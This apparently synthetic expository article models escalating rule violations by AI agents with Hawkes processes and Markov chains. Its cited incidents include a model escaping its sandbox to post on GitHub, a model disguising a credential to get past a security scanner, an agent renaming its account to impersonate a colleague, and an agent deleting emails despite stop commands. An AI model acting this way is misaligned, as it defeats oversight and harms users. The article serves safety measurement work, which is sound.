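# Self-Exciting and Markov-Chain Models of Escalating Rule Violations by AI Agents

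## What does it mean for one rule violation to make the next more likely?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a tool, reading the result and choosing what to do next. Developers and users give agents rules, such as which systems they may access or when they must ask permission, and agents sometimes break them. One breach may make another more likely. If breaches were instead independent, the risk over a long run could be calculated from a single number, the chance of a breach at each decision. Statisticians have two standard families of models for events that depend on one another. Self-exciting processes come from the study of earthquakes and aftershocks, and Markov chains describe movement between a small number of states.

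OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a run in which one breach followed another. A model built to work alone for long periods took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit through GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off outside systems. It then got past the restrictions and submitted its results on GitHub.

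The first breach made the second possible, since the model could not have reached GitHub from inside the sandbox. But a single aim, getting the submission in, could explain both. OpenAI adds that earlier models were less persistent and gave up on the submission. A more persistent model might break more rules per run even if no breach affected the next. One anecdote cannot distinguish state dependence, where a past violation itself changes the probability of later ones, from heterogeneity, where runs differ in risk from the start and violations accumulate in some of them without one causing another.

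### Steps, violations and errors

A step is one decision by the agent, usually one tool call or message. A trajectory, or run, is the sequence of the agent's steps and observations on one task, and T is the number of steps in it. A violation is a step that breaks a stated rule or constraint. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent safety, uses similar units. An evaluator receives a run as a numbered list of messages and has to identify the agent messages at which a violation occurs.

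An error is a mistaken step, which may or may not break a rule. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) discusses a run that contains both errors and a violation. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The renaming was a violation, because the task did not authorise changes to user accounts. The misdirected message and the waiting were errors, so the run contains a long series of errors but only one violation, near the start.

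The difference between errors and violations matters because most of the data on agents concern errors. An agent can often fix a malformed tool call with no lasting harm, whereas an unauthorised disclosure remains a violation even if the final answer is correct. A pattern found in errors may also hold for violations, but showing this requires a separate argument.

### The independent baseline and the general form

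Suppose that every step breaks a rule with the same probability p, whatever has happened before. The agent gets through T steps without a violation with probability (1 − p)^T, so the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^T.

If an agent has a probability p = 0.01 of breaking a rule at each step, regardless of what happened earlier, the chance of at least one violation in T = 100 steps is 63%. The chance of a run with no violations falls below one half at 69 steps. Cutting p to 0.001 lowers the chance of a violation in 100 steps to just under 10%, but over 1,000 steps it is again 63%. Violations can also cluster by chance. With p = 0.01, about 26% of 100-step runs contain two or more violations, even though none of them influences any other.

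To drop the assumption of independence one needs the hazard, which is the probability that an event happens at this step, given that it has not happened before. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the hazards of a first violation at successive steps, the probability of reaching step T without one is

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T).

This follows from the chain rule of probability and holds for any pattern of dependence. In the baseline, every h equals p. If the hazard is 1% at each of the first fifty steps and 3% at each of the next fifty, the probability of at least one violation by step 100 is 87%.

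Researchers estimate a hazard by following many runs and measuring, at each step, what share of the runs that have not yet had the event have it at that step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for an agent's first claim that ends the episode. An agent that has made no claim by step 20 counts as censored, meaning that its waiting time is known only to be longer than 20 steps.

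The hazard in a run can depend on the task, the safeguards in force and everything that has happened so far, including past violations. *Agentic Pressure* (2026) gives the example of a travel-planning agent with a hard rule against air travel and a user who urgently had to reach Tokyo by 09:00. The agent searched the rail routes, learned that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, and checked alternatives. It decided to book a flight "as an exception" only after confirming that no permitted option met the deadline. The hazard presumably rose during the search, before the agent had broken the rule. A rising hazard is therefore weak evidence by itself that violations lead to more violations.

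### Is the hazard constant?

The best-known constant-hazard account of AI agents covers failures at tasks rather than rule violations. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) reanalysed data from METR, a research organisation that compares agents' success on tasks with the time humans need for them. He found that a model with a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fits the data roughly as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the task length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-hour tasks would complete 25% of two-hour tasks.

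Ord justifies a constant hazard by treating a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one means failing the whole task. The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is about 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A constant hazard is also memoryless, meaning that the chance of failing in the next minute is the same however far the agent has come. Ord thought this would be a surprising property for a reasoning agent.

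Ord changed his mind within a year. In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an additional shape parameter, and the hazard falls during a task if the parameter is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1. Every AI model had a value below 1, and the leading models were between 0.6 and 0.9. The value for humans was about 0.37. The following month, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably do not have a constant hazard. Hamilton was more guarded about his own result, because METR's logistic curve fitted about equally well and the data barely separate a task's length from its difficulty.

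That last worry is decisive because Zhao (2026) proves, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, that constant hazards that differ from task to task can produce the same kind of curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per minute and the other half 1%. The average hazard in the first minute is 5.5%. After thirty minutes, nearly all the surviving attempts are at the easier tasks, and the average has dropped to about 1.5%, although no task's hazard has changed. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

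Zhao addresses this by comparing repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard within each task is constant, succeeding twice is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a version twice as long, so the curve for double success should be the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of task length. A smaller shift points to a hazard that rises within the task. In METR's data, Zhao found no model with a shift reliably above one doubling, so there is no sign of a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, all five frontier models had shifts reliably below one doubling. The newer release is less clear. The result held for three of the five frontier models that had enough runs from separate batches, and for none of ten when Zhao kept only tasks with measured rather than estimated human times. A smaller shift could also mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs.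 I think the case for a falling hazard fails if it assumed that one curve suffices, while the case for a rising hazard is still conditional.

Differences between runs can also make one violation appear to raise the chance of the next. Suppose half of all runs have a fixed violation rate of 0.2% per step and the other half 1.8%, for an average of 1%. A run with a violation at its first step probably belongs to the riskier half, so its expected rate at the next step is 1.64%. An observer would see violations following violations even though there is no state dependence. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that a tool call off the usual solution path raises the chance of another by 22.7 percentage points. That increase may also reflect differences between runs, and such calls need not break a rule.

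### More frequent, more persistent or more serious

"Escalate" can mean that an agent's violations become more frequent. The intensity measures this as the current rate of violations given the history of the run. An agent that commits one violation in its first fifty steps and six in the next fifty has escalated in this sense, even if all seven are trivial.

Repeated violations can also result from a single fault that persists. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, could not stop an OpenClaw agent that was working through her inbox, despite repeated commands. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) more cautiously describes attempted deletions. Yue said the agent had lost her instruction to seek approval when context compaction shortened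 its record of earlier text to save space. If so, the lost instruction explains the whole series, even if no deletion made the next more likely.

The seriousness of violations is separate from their number. In another run that OpenAI describes, a model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential to get past it. The run had only two breaches, but the second defeated a safeguard. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades 44 incidents in four tiers for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception. Each incident gets one grade per axis, so the catalogue does not measure whether agents climb the tiers during a run.

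### Three risk curves

"Cumulative risk" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to at least three quantities that accumulate over a run. The first-violation curve gives the probability of at least one violation by step T. The violation-count curve gives the expected number of violations by step T. The irreversible-failure curve gives the probability that the run has reached a state it cannot leave by step T, such as having lost data with no backup.

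If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule at each step, independently of earlier steps, 63% of 100-step runs contain at least one violation, and the average is exactly one per run. About 5% of runs suffer irreversible damage if one violation in twenty causes it. If violations instead arrive in bunches of four, with the same average of one per run, only about 22% of runs contain any. Whether bunching makes the agent safer depends on whether a user cares about the number of affected runs or about how bad an affected run gets.

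State dependence also affects the curves unequally. If only past violations raise the risk, the first-violation curve stays at its baseline however strongly violations trigger one another, because no violation has happened yet. State dependence then changes only the violation count and, where violations can do lasting damage, irreversible failure. A test that records only whether a run contained a violation can't detect this effect.

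Run length complicates the choice further. *MetaAct* (2026), which studies executable constraints on agents' actions, compares agents in a simulated science environment. The unconstrained agent often ended its episode within one or two steps of a particular error, and took only 220 actions over 20 episodes. Constrained versions took 625 actions, giving them more opportunities to break a rule. Violations per action would have compared truncated runs with long ones, so *MetaAct* uses the rate per episode as its main measure there.

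### Two families of models

In a self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Alan Hawkes's model was used early on in seismology, where one earthquake sets off aftershocks. Researchers have since applied it to other clustered events; *A new method for augmenting short time series* (2026) applies it to pain crises in sickle cell disease. For an AI agent, the rate of violations is a baseline that doesn't depend on earlier violations, plus a contribution from each past violation that usually fades with time. The branching ratio, which is the average number of further violations that one violation directly triggers, governs how large a cluster grows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) already proposes a Hawkes process for AI agents, but for harm that spreads between agents in a fleet. The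 model for a single run has the same structure, but uses the agent's own past violations instead of those of other agents.

A Markov chain describes the agent's condition instead of its list of past violations. At each step the agent is in one of a few states, and its chances of moving to another depend only on the current one. Three states are enough for a first model: compliant, deviant (off course but able to return) and absorbing, which the agent never leaves. Wang and colleagues model errors with such a chain, whose states are clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed execution. An agent in the deviant state stays there until it recovers or breaks down, however long ago it entered. In a Hawkes process with a fading kernel (the function that sets how much a past violation still adds to the current risk), the extra risk wears off even if the agent does nothing to recover.

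## How does a self-exciting process describe repeated violations?

A Hawkes process converts the record of an agent's past violations into a current rate of new ones. Alan Hawkes introduced the model in 1971, and Brisley (2025), in *Modeling and Applications of Discrete-Time Hawkes Processes*, gives its standard form. If an agent broke rules at times t₁, t₂ and so on, its intensity at a later time t is

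λ(t) = μ + φ(t − t₁) + φ(t − t₂) + …

with one term for every violation before t. Here μ is the baseline rate and φ is the kernel, so φ(u) is the amount that a violation still adds to the intensity u steps later.

The most common choice is the exponential kernel, φ(u) = α·exp(−βu), where α is the size of the jump after a violation and β sets how fast the effect fades. If μ = 0.01, α = 0.16 and β = 0.2, with time in steps, the intensity before the first violation is 0.01, or one violation per hundred steps. These values are illustrative, not estimates from any agent. The first violation raises the intensity to 0.17. If the agent then follows the rules, the intensity falls to about 0.07 after five steps, 0.03 after ten and 0.013 after twenty. If the agent instead breaks another rule after five steps, the intensity jumps from 0.07 to 0.23.

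With an exponential kernel, the whole history reduces to one number, the excess of the intensity over the baseline. This excess is multiplied by exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 at each step and grows by 0.16 at each violation. Zhu (2013), in *Nonlinear Hawkes Processes*, notes that this makes the process Markov, whereas most other kernels make the future depend on the entire past. A sum of exponentials can approximate a slower decay. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, use 20 exponentials to approximate a long-tailed kernel in a simulation of human oversight of an AI agent.

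The effect of an agent's violation may not fade. A violation may raise the risk of further violations because its text is still in the agent's context, in which case its influence might weaken as newer text accumulates. But if the agent has changed a permission setting, the extra risk lasts until somebody changes it back, and a fading kernel describes it poorly.

### The branching ratio and the family tree

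Adding up everything that one violation contributes over all later times gives the branching ratio. For the exponential kernel this is the area under α·exp(−βu) from zero to infinity, so

n = α/β = 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

One violation therefore triggers 0.8 further violations directly, on average. Brisley credits Hawkes and Oakes with showing in 1974 that the process can equivalently be described as a set of family trees. Some violations, called immigrants, arrive at the baseline rate μ and have no parent. Every violation, immigrant or not, produces offspring at rate φ(u), independently of the others. The two descriptions agree because the rates of independent random streams add, and their sum is the intensity above.

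The family tree makes the averages easy to find. An immigrant has n children on average, n² grandchildren, n³ great-grandchildren and so on. As long as n is below 1, the mean size of a cluster, counting the immigrant, is

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n),

which is 5 when n = 0.8. Immigrants start new clusters at a rate of 0.01 per step and each cluster contains five violations on average, so the long-run rate is μ/(1 − n) = 0.05 per step. Four out of five violations in a long record then have a parent. A modest change in n has a large effect near 1: at n = 0.9 the mean cluster doubles to ten violations, with the baseline unchanged.

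The model also gives the probability that a particular violation was an immigrant, which is the baseline's share of the intensity at that moment. For a violation five steps after the only earlier one, this probability is 0.01/0.069, or about 15%, which leaves an 85% probability that the earlier violation was its parent. These probabilities depend on the assumed baseline, so they don't establish causes on their own. An analyst who fits one μ to runs with different baselines will count the extra violations in the riskier runs as offspring, and may report a large branching ratio even if no violation triggered another.

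### How large the clusters get

The average cluster size hides a very uneven distribution. Each violation has a Poisson-distributed number of children with mean n, and the probability that a cluster contains exactly k violations is then

P(k) = exp(−nk)·(nk)^(k−1)/k!

This is the Borel distribution. A cluster of k violations must have exactly k − 1 children in total, because every violation except the immigrant is the child of another. The probability that k violations have k − 1 children in total is exp(−nk)·(nk)^(k−1)/(k−1)!. Only one in k of the possible orderings of those numbers of children continues the cluster to its last member, since the others run out of children too early, so dividing by k gives the formula.

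| Violations in the cluster | n = 0.5 | n = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.7% | 44.9% |
| 2 | 18.4% | 16.2% |
| 3–4 | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| 5–9 | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| 10 or more | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Mean size | 2 | 5 |

Even at n = 0.8, almost half of all clusters consist of a single violation that triggers no others. But the 12% of clusters with ten or more violations contain about 59% of all violations, and about 5% of clusters have at least twenty. The standard deviation of the cluster size is 10, twice the mean. At n = 0.5, the standard deviation is 2, and fewer than one cluster in a thousand has twenty or more violations.

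A tester who sees a few dozen isolated violations might conclude that one violation doesn't lead to others, even though most of the expected harm comes from clusters too rare to have appeared yet.

### How the rate builds up from a clean start

An agent usually begins a run with no violations behind it, so the long-run rate of 0.05 doesn't apply at first. Let X(t) be the average excess of the intensity over the baseline, across many runs. The excess fades at rate β. New violations arrive at an average rate of μ + X(t), and each one adds α. The change in X per step is therefore

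α(μ + X) − βX = αμ − (β − α)X,

starting from X = 0. Solving this equation and adding the baseline gives the mean intensity at time t:

μ/(1 − n) − [μn/(1 − n)]·exp(−(β − α)t).

In the example, the average rate after t steps is 0.05 − 0.04·exp(−0.04t). It starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.03 after about 17 steps, 0.045 by step 50, and 0.049 by step 100. The direct effect of a single violation fades with a time constant of 1/β = 5 steps, but the average rate approaches its limit with a time constant of 1/(β − α) = 25 steps because triggered violations can trigger more violations.

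No single run follows this smooth curve. At step 50, about 61% of runs have had no violation and still have an intensity of 0.01, while the other 39% have an average intensity of about 0.10. The mean rises only because of runs that have already had a violation, so a plot of the average rate would wrongly suggest that individual runs deteriorate gradually.

### At and above a branching ratio of one

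The same equation applies when violations trigger one another more strongly. If α equals β, the branching ratio is 1 and the mean intensity never levels off. With α = β = 0.2, it grows linearly, as 0.01 + 0.002t, and reaches 0.21 violations per step by step 100. Raising α to 0.24 makes the branching ratio 1.2 and the growth exponential. The mean intensity is then 0.39 violations per step at step 50 and 3.2 at step 100.

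Zhu calls these regimes sub-critical (n below 1), critical (n equal to 1) and super-critical (n above 1). At n = 1, every cluster still ends eventually, but the mean cluster size is infinite. At n = 1.2, 31% of clusters never end and the other 69% die out by chance, many after one violation. A super-critical agent could therefore behave well in many short tests.

In Zhu's classification, if the intensity is a simple sum of contributions, n above 1 leads to exponential growth, which is still finite at any given moment. This is more precise than Brisley's description of n below 1 as the condition that keeps the process from producing infinitely many events in a finite time. Stability depends on the response to accumulated violations as well as on the kernel. In Zhu's example of an explosion in finite time, the kernel's area is only one half, but the intensity grows as the 3/2 power of the summed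 contributions. In another of his examples, the intensity grows as their square root, and the process settles down even though the kernel's area is 2.

The threshold at 1 also makes less difference over a short run than a reader might expect from the names. With β = 0.2 and a baseline of 0.01, branching ratios of 0.95, 1 and 1.05 give mean intensities at step 50 of about 0.085, 0.11 and 0.146. Whether the intensity would eventually grow without bound matters little to a user whose task ends at step 50, and it will be hard to tell from runs of that length whether the agent's branching ratio is above or below 1.

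### Steps instead of continuous time

So far violations could happen at any moment, but an agent makes decisions one at a time. The discrete-time version replaces the elapsed time by a whole number of steps. Let Y_s equal 1 if step s was a violation and 0 otherwise. The intensity at step t is then

λ_t = μ + φ(1)·Y_{t−1} + φ(2)·Y_{t−2} + …

The same parameters give different results in discrete time. Evaluating 0.16·exp(−0.2u) only at u = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives contributions that sum to 0.72 instead of 0.8, which shrinks the mean cluster from 5 violations to 3.6. The geometric kernel in *Estimation of Multivariate Discrete Hawkes Processes* (Brisley, Ross and colleagues, 2023) avoids this. Its contribution at lag d is n·b·(1 − b)^(d−1), for some b between 0 and 1, and these contributions sum to exactly n. With n = 0.8 and b = 0.2, they are 0.16, 0.128, 0.102 and so on, which keeps both the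 initial jump and the average delay of five steps.

The unit of time also matters. Yan and colleagues count elapsed minutes in one set of agent logs and decisions in another, which had no timestamps for individual steps. Minutes include time when the agent can't break any rule, such as when it is waiting for a program to finish. Counting steps seems better if violations influence later ones through the agent's context, since the context changes only when the agent acts or receives a result.

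Brisley and colleagues treat λ_t as the mean of a Poisson count, which permits several events in the same interval. An agent's step either breaks a rule or doesn't, so λ_t has to become a probability. A suitable link is

p_t = 1 − exp(−λ_t),

which is the chance that a Poisson count with mean λ_t is at least one. For small intensities it changes almost nothing: 0.01 becomes 0.00995 and 0.17 becomes 0.156. An intensity of 3.2, which can't be a probability, becomes 0.96. Yan and colleagues use this link for recorded agent decisions, and multiply the intensity by the number of tool calls in the decision, because each call is another opportunity to go wrong. At an intensity of 0.05 per call, a decision with four calls fails with probability 18%. Their events are errors, such as malformed calls and unavailable programs.

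### What runaway excitation becomes under the cap

Exponential growth can't continue when probabilities stay below 1. For example, under the geometric kernel with n = 1.2 and b = 0.2, if the agent broke a rule at every step, its intensity would approach 0.01 + 1.2 = 1.21. The link converts this to a probability of 70%, which is the upper limit for the next violation under any history.

The long-run share of steps on which such an agent breaks a rule, p, also has an upper limit. The average intensity is μ + np, and because the curve 1 − exp(−x) flattens as x grows, fluctuations around that average can only lower the average probability of a violation. So p can be at most 1 − exp(−(μ + np)). Solving for p gives a limit of about 35% at n = 1.2 and 94% at n = 3. At n = 0.8 the limit is 4.5%, slightly below the 5% of the uncapped model.

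Every burst of triggered violations is also certain to end eventually. With n = 1.2, the probability that the violations so far will trigger nothing more is at least exp(−6), about 0.25%, even after an unbroken series of violations. A burst may still easily outlast a run of a few hundred steps. The capped model therefore produces long spells of frequent violations with occasional returns to the baseline, rather than an explosion.

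In a capped model, the branching ratio n no longer exactly equals the expected number of direct successors per violation. Two causes that coincide in one step still produce only one violation, so an isolated violation with n = 0.8 has about 0.77 direct successors. The gap widens as violations become denser. Anyone who reports a branching ratio from a capped model should say whether it is n or the expected number of direct successors.

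### Several rules that excite one another

Agents work under many rules, and breaking one may raise the risk of breaking another. In a multivariate Hawkes process, each type of violation has its own baseline and intensity, and each ordered pair of types has its own kernel. A table of branching ratios replaces the single n. Its entry for types A and B is the average number of B violations that one A violation triggers directly. The condition n < 1 is replaced by the condition that the table's spectral radius, the factor by which successive generations grow in the long run, is below 1.

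Strong links between types can make a system unstable even when each type alone looks safe. For example, suppose an unauthorised access triggers an average of 0.5 further accesses and 0.6 false reports, and a false report triggers an average of 0.5 further false reports and 0.6 accesses. Each violation then has an average of 1.1 children, which puts the agent above the threshold. An auditor who looked only at accesses triggered by accesses would find an average of 0.5, which is below it.

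Excitation behaves differently when it runs in only one direction. In OpenAI's speedrun case, the model had to get out of its sandbox before it could submit anything to GitHub, but a submission doesn't obviously lead to another escape. If each type has a ratio of 0.2 with itself and every escape directly triggers three prohibited submissions, an initial escape leads to an average of 1.25 escapes (itself included) and about 4.7 submissions. The spectral radius is still 0.2, and the cluster can't grow without limit, because submissions don't trigger further escapes.

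Yan and colleagues divide agent errors into action incidents, such as an invalid tool call, and state incidents, in which the agent holds or reports a false belief about its environment. In their example from a recorded coding session, the agent tried to read a script through a wrong path, although an earlier search had shown the right one. About three minutes later, it reported that a piece of setup was missing from a file it had inspected, although the file contained it. A cross-exciting model would raise the rate of state incidents after the failed read, but the session shows only that one error came before the other.

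### Severity and deterrence

A mark is information attached to an event, such as the severity of a violation. In a marked Hawkes process the kernel depends on the mark, so a serious violation can raise the intensity more, or for longer, than a trivial one. If each minor violation triggers 0.5 others on average, each serious one triggers 2, and one violation in ten is serious, the overall branching ratio is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.65. The process is stable as long as fewer than a third of violations are serious.

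In this simple version, violations become more frequent but not more serious, since every new violation has the same chance of being a serious one. Yan and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption about their incidents. The model must be extended to describe an agent that progresses from small breaches to large ones. One can let the severity of a violation depend on earlier ones, or treat minor and serious violations as two types and let minor violations raise the rate of serious ones.

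Violations may also lower later risk. An agent whose forbidden call fails might abandon the plan behind it, or an operator might tighten its permissions after an alert. A kernel with negative values can represent this, provided that the intensity never falls below zero. Yan and colleagues allow negative weights in the models they fit to logs, but they sum the history terms and replace a negative total with zero before adding the baseline. Past incidents can therefore offset one another but never push the risk below the baseline, so this version cannot represent an agent that becomes safer than it was at the start. Applying the zero floor to the whole intensity, including the baseline, would allow it.

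Deterrence usually has a much smaller effect than excitation because the baseline risk is already low. With a baseline of 0.01, a violation that removes all risk for the next five steps prevents 0.05 violations on average, whereas an exciting violation in the earlier example causes 0.8. Deterrence can prevent more violations during a burst, when it also cancels the risk added by earlier violations. For kernels with both positive and negative values, Brisley keeps the process stable by requiring the positive values to sum to less than 1.

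### Violent incidents in a psychiatric hospital

The closest precedent for fitting these models to misconduct is a study of human violence by Brisley and colleagues, which covered incidents in the twelve wards of a forensic psychiatric hospital from June 2012 to the start of 2019. Staff wrote down the times by hand and mostly rounded them to five minutes, and about 11% of incidents shared a five-minute slot with another. The continuous-time model doesn't allow two incidents at the same time, so the researchers used the discrete-time version.

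Each ward has its own baseline, which varies with the hour of the day, and a geometric kernel connects every ward to itself and to all the others. The mark records whether staff sounded an alarm, which the whole hospital could hear. They sounded it for particularly violent incidents, about 14% of the total. The model gives incidents with an alarm an additional branching ratio for every pair of wards. That makes 288 ratios to estimate, so the researchers added a penalty that shrinks most of them towards zero.

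They then compared models by the log probability each assigned to the final 15% of the record, where higher is better. A model with only the baselines scored −4,947. Letting incidents excite later ones in the same ward raised the score to −4,742. This was nearly all of the improvement, since adding excitation between wards and the effect of alarms raised it only to −4,736. In the full model, the baseline accounted for 87% of incidents, ordinary excitation for 11% and alarms for 2%, and the average delay between an incident and those it triggered was 1.7 days.

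Brisley's 2025 thesis refits the model with an extra year of data. The baseline now also varies with the year, the weekday and the season, and incidents with an alarm have their own decay rates. The new fit attributes only 50% of incidents to the baseline, with 25% attributed to ordinary excitation and 25% to alarms. In a single long series the triggered share equals the branching ratio, so the ratio for the same hospital is roughly 0.13 in the earlier fit and 0.5 in the new one. The average delay is about 2 days for ordinary incidents, 27 days after an alarm in the same ward, and 66 days after an alarm in a different ward.

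A 66-day delay is hard to distinguish from a slow change in the baseline, which the thesis lets vary by year but not by month. Each of the three most violent patients caused most of their incidents in a single ward. The arrival of such a patient could keep a ward's rate high for months without any incident causing another, and the model might count the increase as excitation because it has no information on individual patients. Brisley treats the alarm effects only as predictive associations, because staff sound alarms for the worst incidents, which may have consequences of their own.

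The predictions are mixed. On the last four and a half months, the full model beats the baseline-only model by 224 points, but 140 of those come from Ward 10. Its simulated forecasts total 233 incidents, while the wards recorded 174. The excess comes mainly from Ward 5, with 67 predicted and 34 observed, and Ward 7, with 58 predicted and 23 observed. Brisley suggests that the long memory of alarms may be responsible. A model can evidently predict well step by step, when it uses every incident up to that moment, and still overestimate the total when it has to simulate the cascades itself. Estimating cumulative risk over a future run requires this kind of simulation.

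Much of the hospital model would transfer to agents. Rule types could replace wards, severity could replace the alarm, and the baseline could vary with the phase of the task instead of the hour of the day. But the hospital produced thousands of incidents in one continuous record, whereas an agent's run may contain one violation or none, and each run starts a new history. Researchers therefore have to pool many runs to estimate a kernel, which brings in differences between runs. Giving each run its own baseline would be the natural way to account for these differences, but a run with two violations contains very little information about whether its baseline was high or the first violation led to the second.

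## How does a Markov chain describe falling into deviance and returning?

The textbook chapter *Markov Chains* illustrates the Markov assumption with a picture from R. A. Howard, in which a frog jumps between lily pads and its chance of landing on a particular pad depends only on the pad it is sitting on. The simplest model of an agent has two states, compliant and deviant, in place of the pads. If the agent is deviant now, its chance of returning to compliance at the next step does not depend on how long it has been deviant or how many times it has deviated before.

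Whoever builds the model decides what counts as a state, which makes the assumption less drastic than it sounds. A Markov chain can easily include the changed permission setting, which a fading kernel describes poorly, because the agent stays deviant until somebody changes the setting back. But once the agent is compliant again, its chance of deviating is the same as if it had never deviated, unless the model has a separate state for compliant agents that have deviated before.

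### Two states

A compliant agent becomes deviant at the next step with probability q, and a deviant agent returns with probability r. A deviant spell lasts k steps if the agent fails to return k − 1 times and then returns, which has probability (1 − r)^(k−1)·r. The mean length of a spell is therefore 1/r, or 1.4 steps at r = 0.7 and 10 steps at r = 0.1. At r = 0.1, about half of all spells end within seven steps, but 12% last more than twenty.

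Over a long run, the agent must enter the deviant state about as often as it leaves. If it spends a share d of its steps there, entries occur at a rate of q(1 − d) per step and returns at a rate of r·d. Setting the two equal gives

d = q/(q + r).

With q = 0.02, the deviant share d is 2.8% when r = 0.7 and 17% when r = 0.1. If an agent starts out compliant, its probability of being deviant after t steps is d × [1 − (1 − q − r)^t], which rises toward d. For r = 0.1, this probability is 12% after ten steps and 15% after twenty.

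Agents that are deviant equally often can have spells of different lengths. An agent with q = 0.14 and r = 0.7 is also deviant 17% of the time, but its spells last 1.4 steps on average instead of 10. The two agents differ in 1 − q − r, which is the chance that a currently deviant agent will be deviant at the next step, minus the same chance for a currently compliant agent. This is 0.88 for the agent with long spells and 0.16 for the one with short spells. If q and r sum to 1, it is zero and the chain reduces to the independent baseline. If they sum to more than 1, a deviant step makes deviance at the next step less likely, which is how the chain represents deterrence.

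### Adding irreversible failure

Adding the absorbing state gives the chain that Wang and colleagues use for errors. The chances of moving from each state to each other state are:

| From | To compliant | To deviant | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 1 − q | q | 0 |
| Deviant | r | 1 − r − b | b |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Here b is the probability that a deviant agent breaks down irreversibly at the next step. The same matrix can describe rule violations, but q, r and b then refer to different events and will generally have different values.

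Take q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05, which Wang and colleagues chose for illustration and did not measure, and an agent that starts out compliant. After one step it is compliant with probability 0.97 and deviant with probability 0.03. After two steps, the probabilities are

- compliant: 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.9484
- deviant: 0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.0501
- failed: 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015

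The first line adds the probability of staying compliant for both steps to the probability of deviating and then returning. Repeating the multiplication gives the probabilities after any number of steps. The last entry, plotted over time, is the irreversible-failure curve.

The hazard of failure rises at first, although q, r and b never change. It is zero at the first step, 0.15% at the second and 0.25% at the third, and it levels off at about 0.46% after roughly ten steps. Every run starts compliant, and none can fail immediately. Later, about 9% of the surviving runs are deviant at any moment, and a deviant agent fails with probability 5% per step. The hazard can therefore rise early in a run even if the agent doesn't get worse the longer it works.

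The zero in the top row means the model assumes that an agent cannot go from compliance to irreversible harm in a single step, for instance by publishing a password in its first breach. Replacing the zero with a small probability would allow for such cases. Another option is to count the agent as deviant from the moment it decides to publish, but an observer may not be able to see that moment.

### The fundamental matrix

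Multiplying step by step is tedious for questions about the whole run, such as how long the agent will last on average. The standard tool is the fundamental matrix, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper that models agent runs as absorbing chains, credits to Kemeny and Snell. One deletes the row and column of the absorbing state and calls what remains Q. In the example Q has the rows (0.97, 0.03) and (0.25, 0.70). The fundamental matrix is

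N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)^(−1),

where I is the identity matrix. This is the matrix version of the series 1 + n + n² + …, which gave the mean cluster size in the self-exciting model.

LibreTexts' *Absorbing Markov Chains* proves what the entries mean. The entries of Q^k are the probabilities of being in each non-absorbing state after k steps. Adding the probabilities of being in a state over all steps gives the expected number of steps that the agent spends there before absorption, counting the starting step. In the example:

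| Starting state | Expected compliant steps | Expected deviant steps | Total before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 200 | 20 | 220 |
| Deviant | 166.7 | 20 | 186.7 |

Counting deviant spells gives the same numbers. Each spell ends in failure with probability b/(r + b) = 1/6, so the agent goes through six spells on average. A spell lasts 1/(r + b) = 3.3 steps on average, so the six total 20 steps. A compliant stretch averaging 1/q = 33.3 steps precedes each spell, and the six stretches total 200 steps.

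The expected number of deviant steps before failure is 1/b, whatever the values of q and r. Better recovery delays failure, but the average number of deviant steps stays the same, spread over a longer run. If every deviant step broke a rule, a cautious agent and a reckless one with the same b would have the same expected number of violations before failure. The cautious agent would do more compliant work in between, but comparing total violations over whole runs would not show this.

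If the run never stops, absorption is certain. LibreTexts proves this by finding a number of steps within which absorption is possible from every starting state. In the example, two steps are enough, and the chance of failing within them is at least 0.0015. The chance of surviving k pairs of steps is then at most 0.9985^k, which tends to zero as k grows. But agents' tasks end, so a model of a real run needs a second absorbing state for completion. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* therefore uses one absorbing state for success and another for fatal failure.

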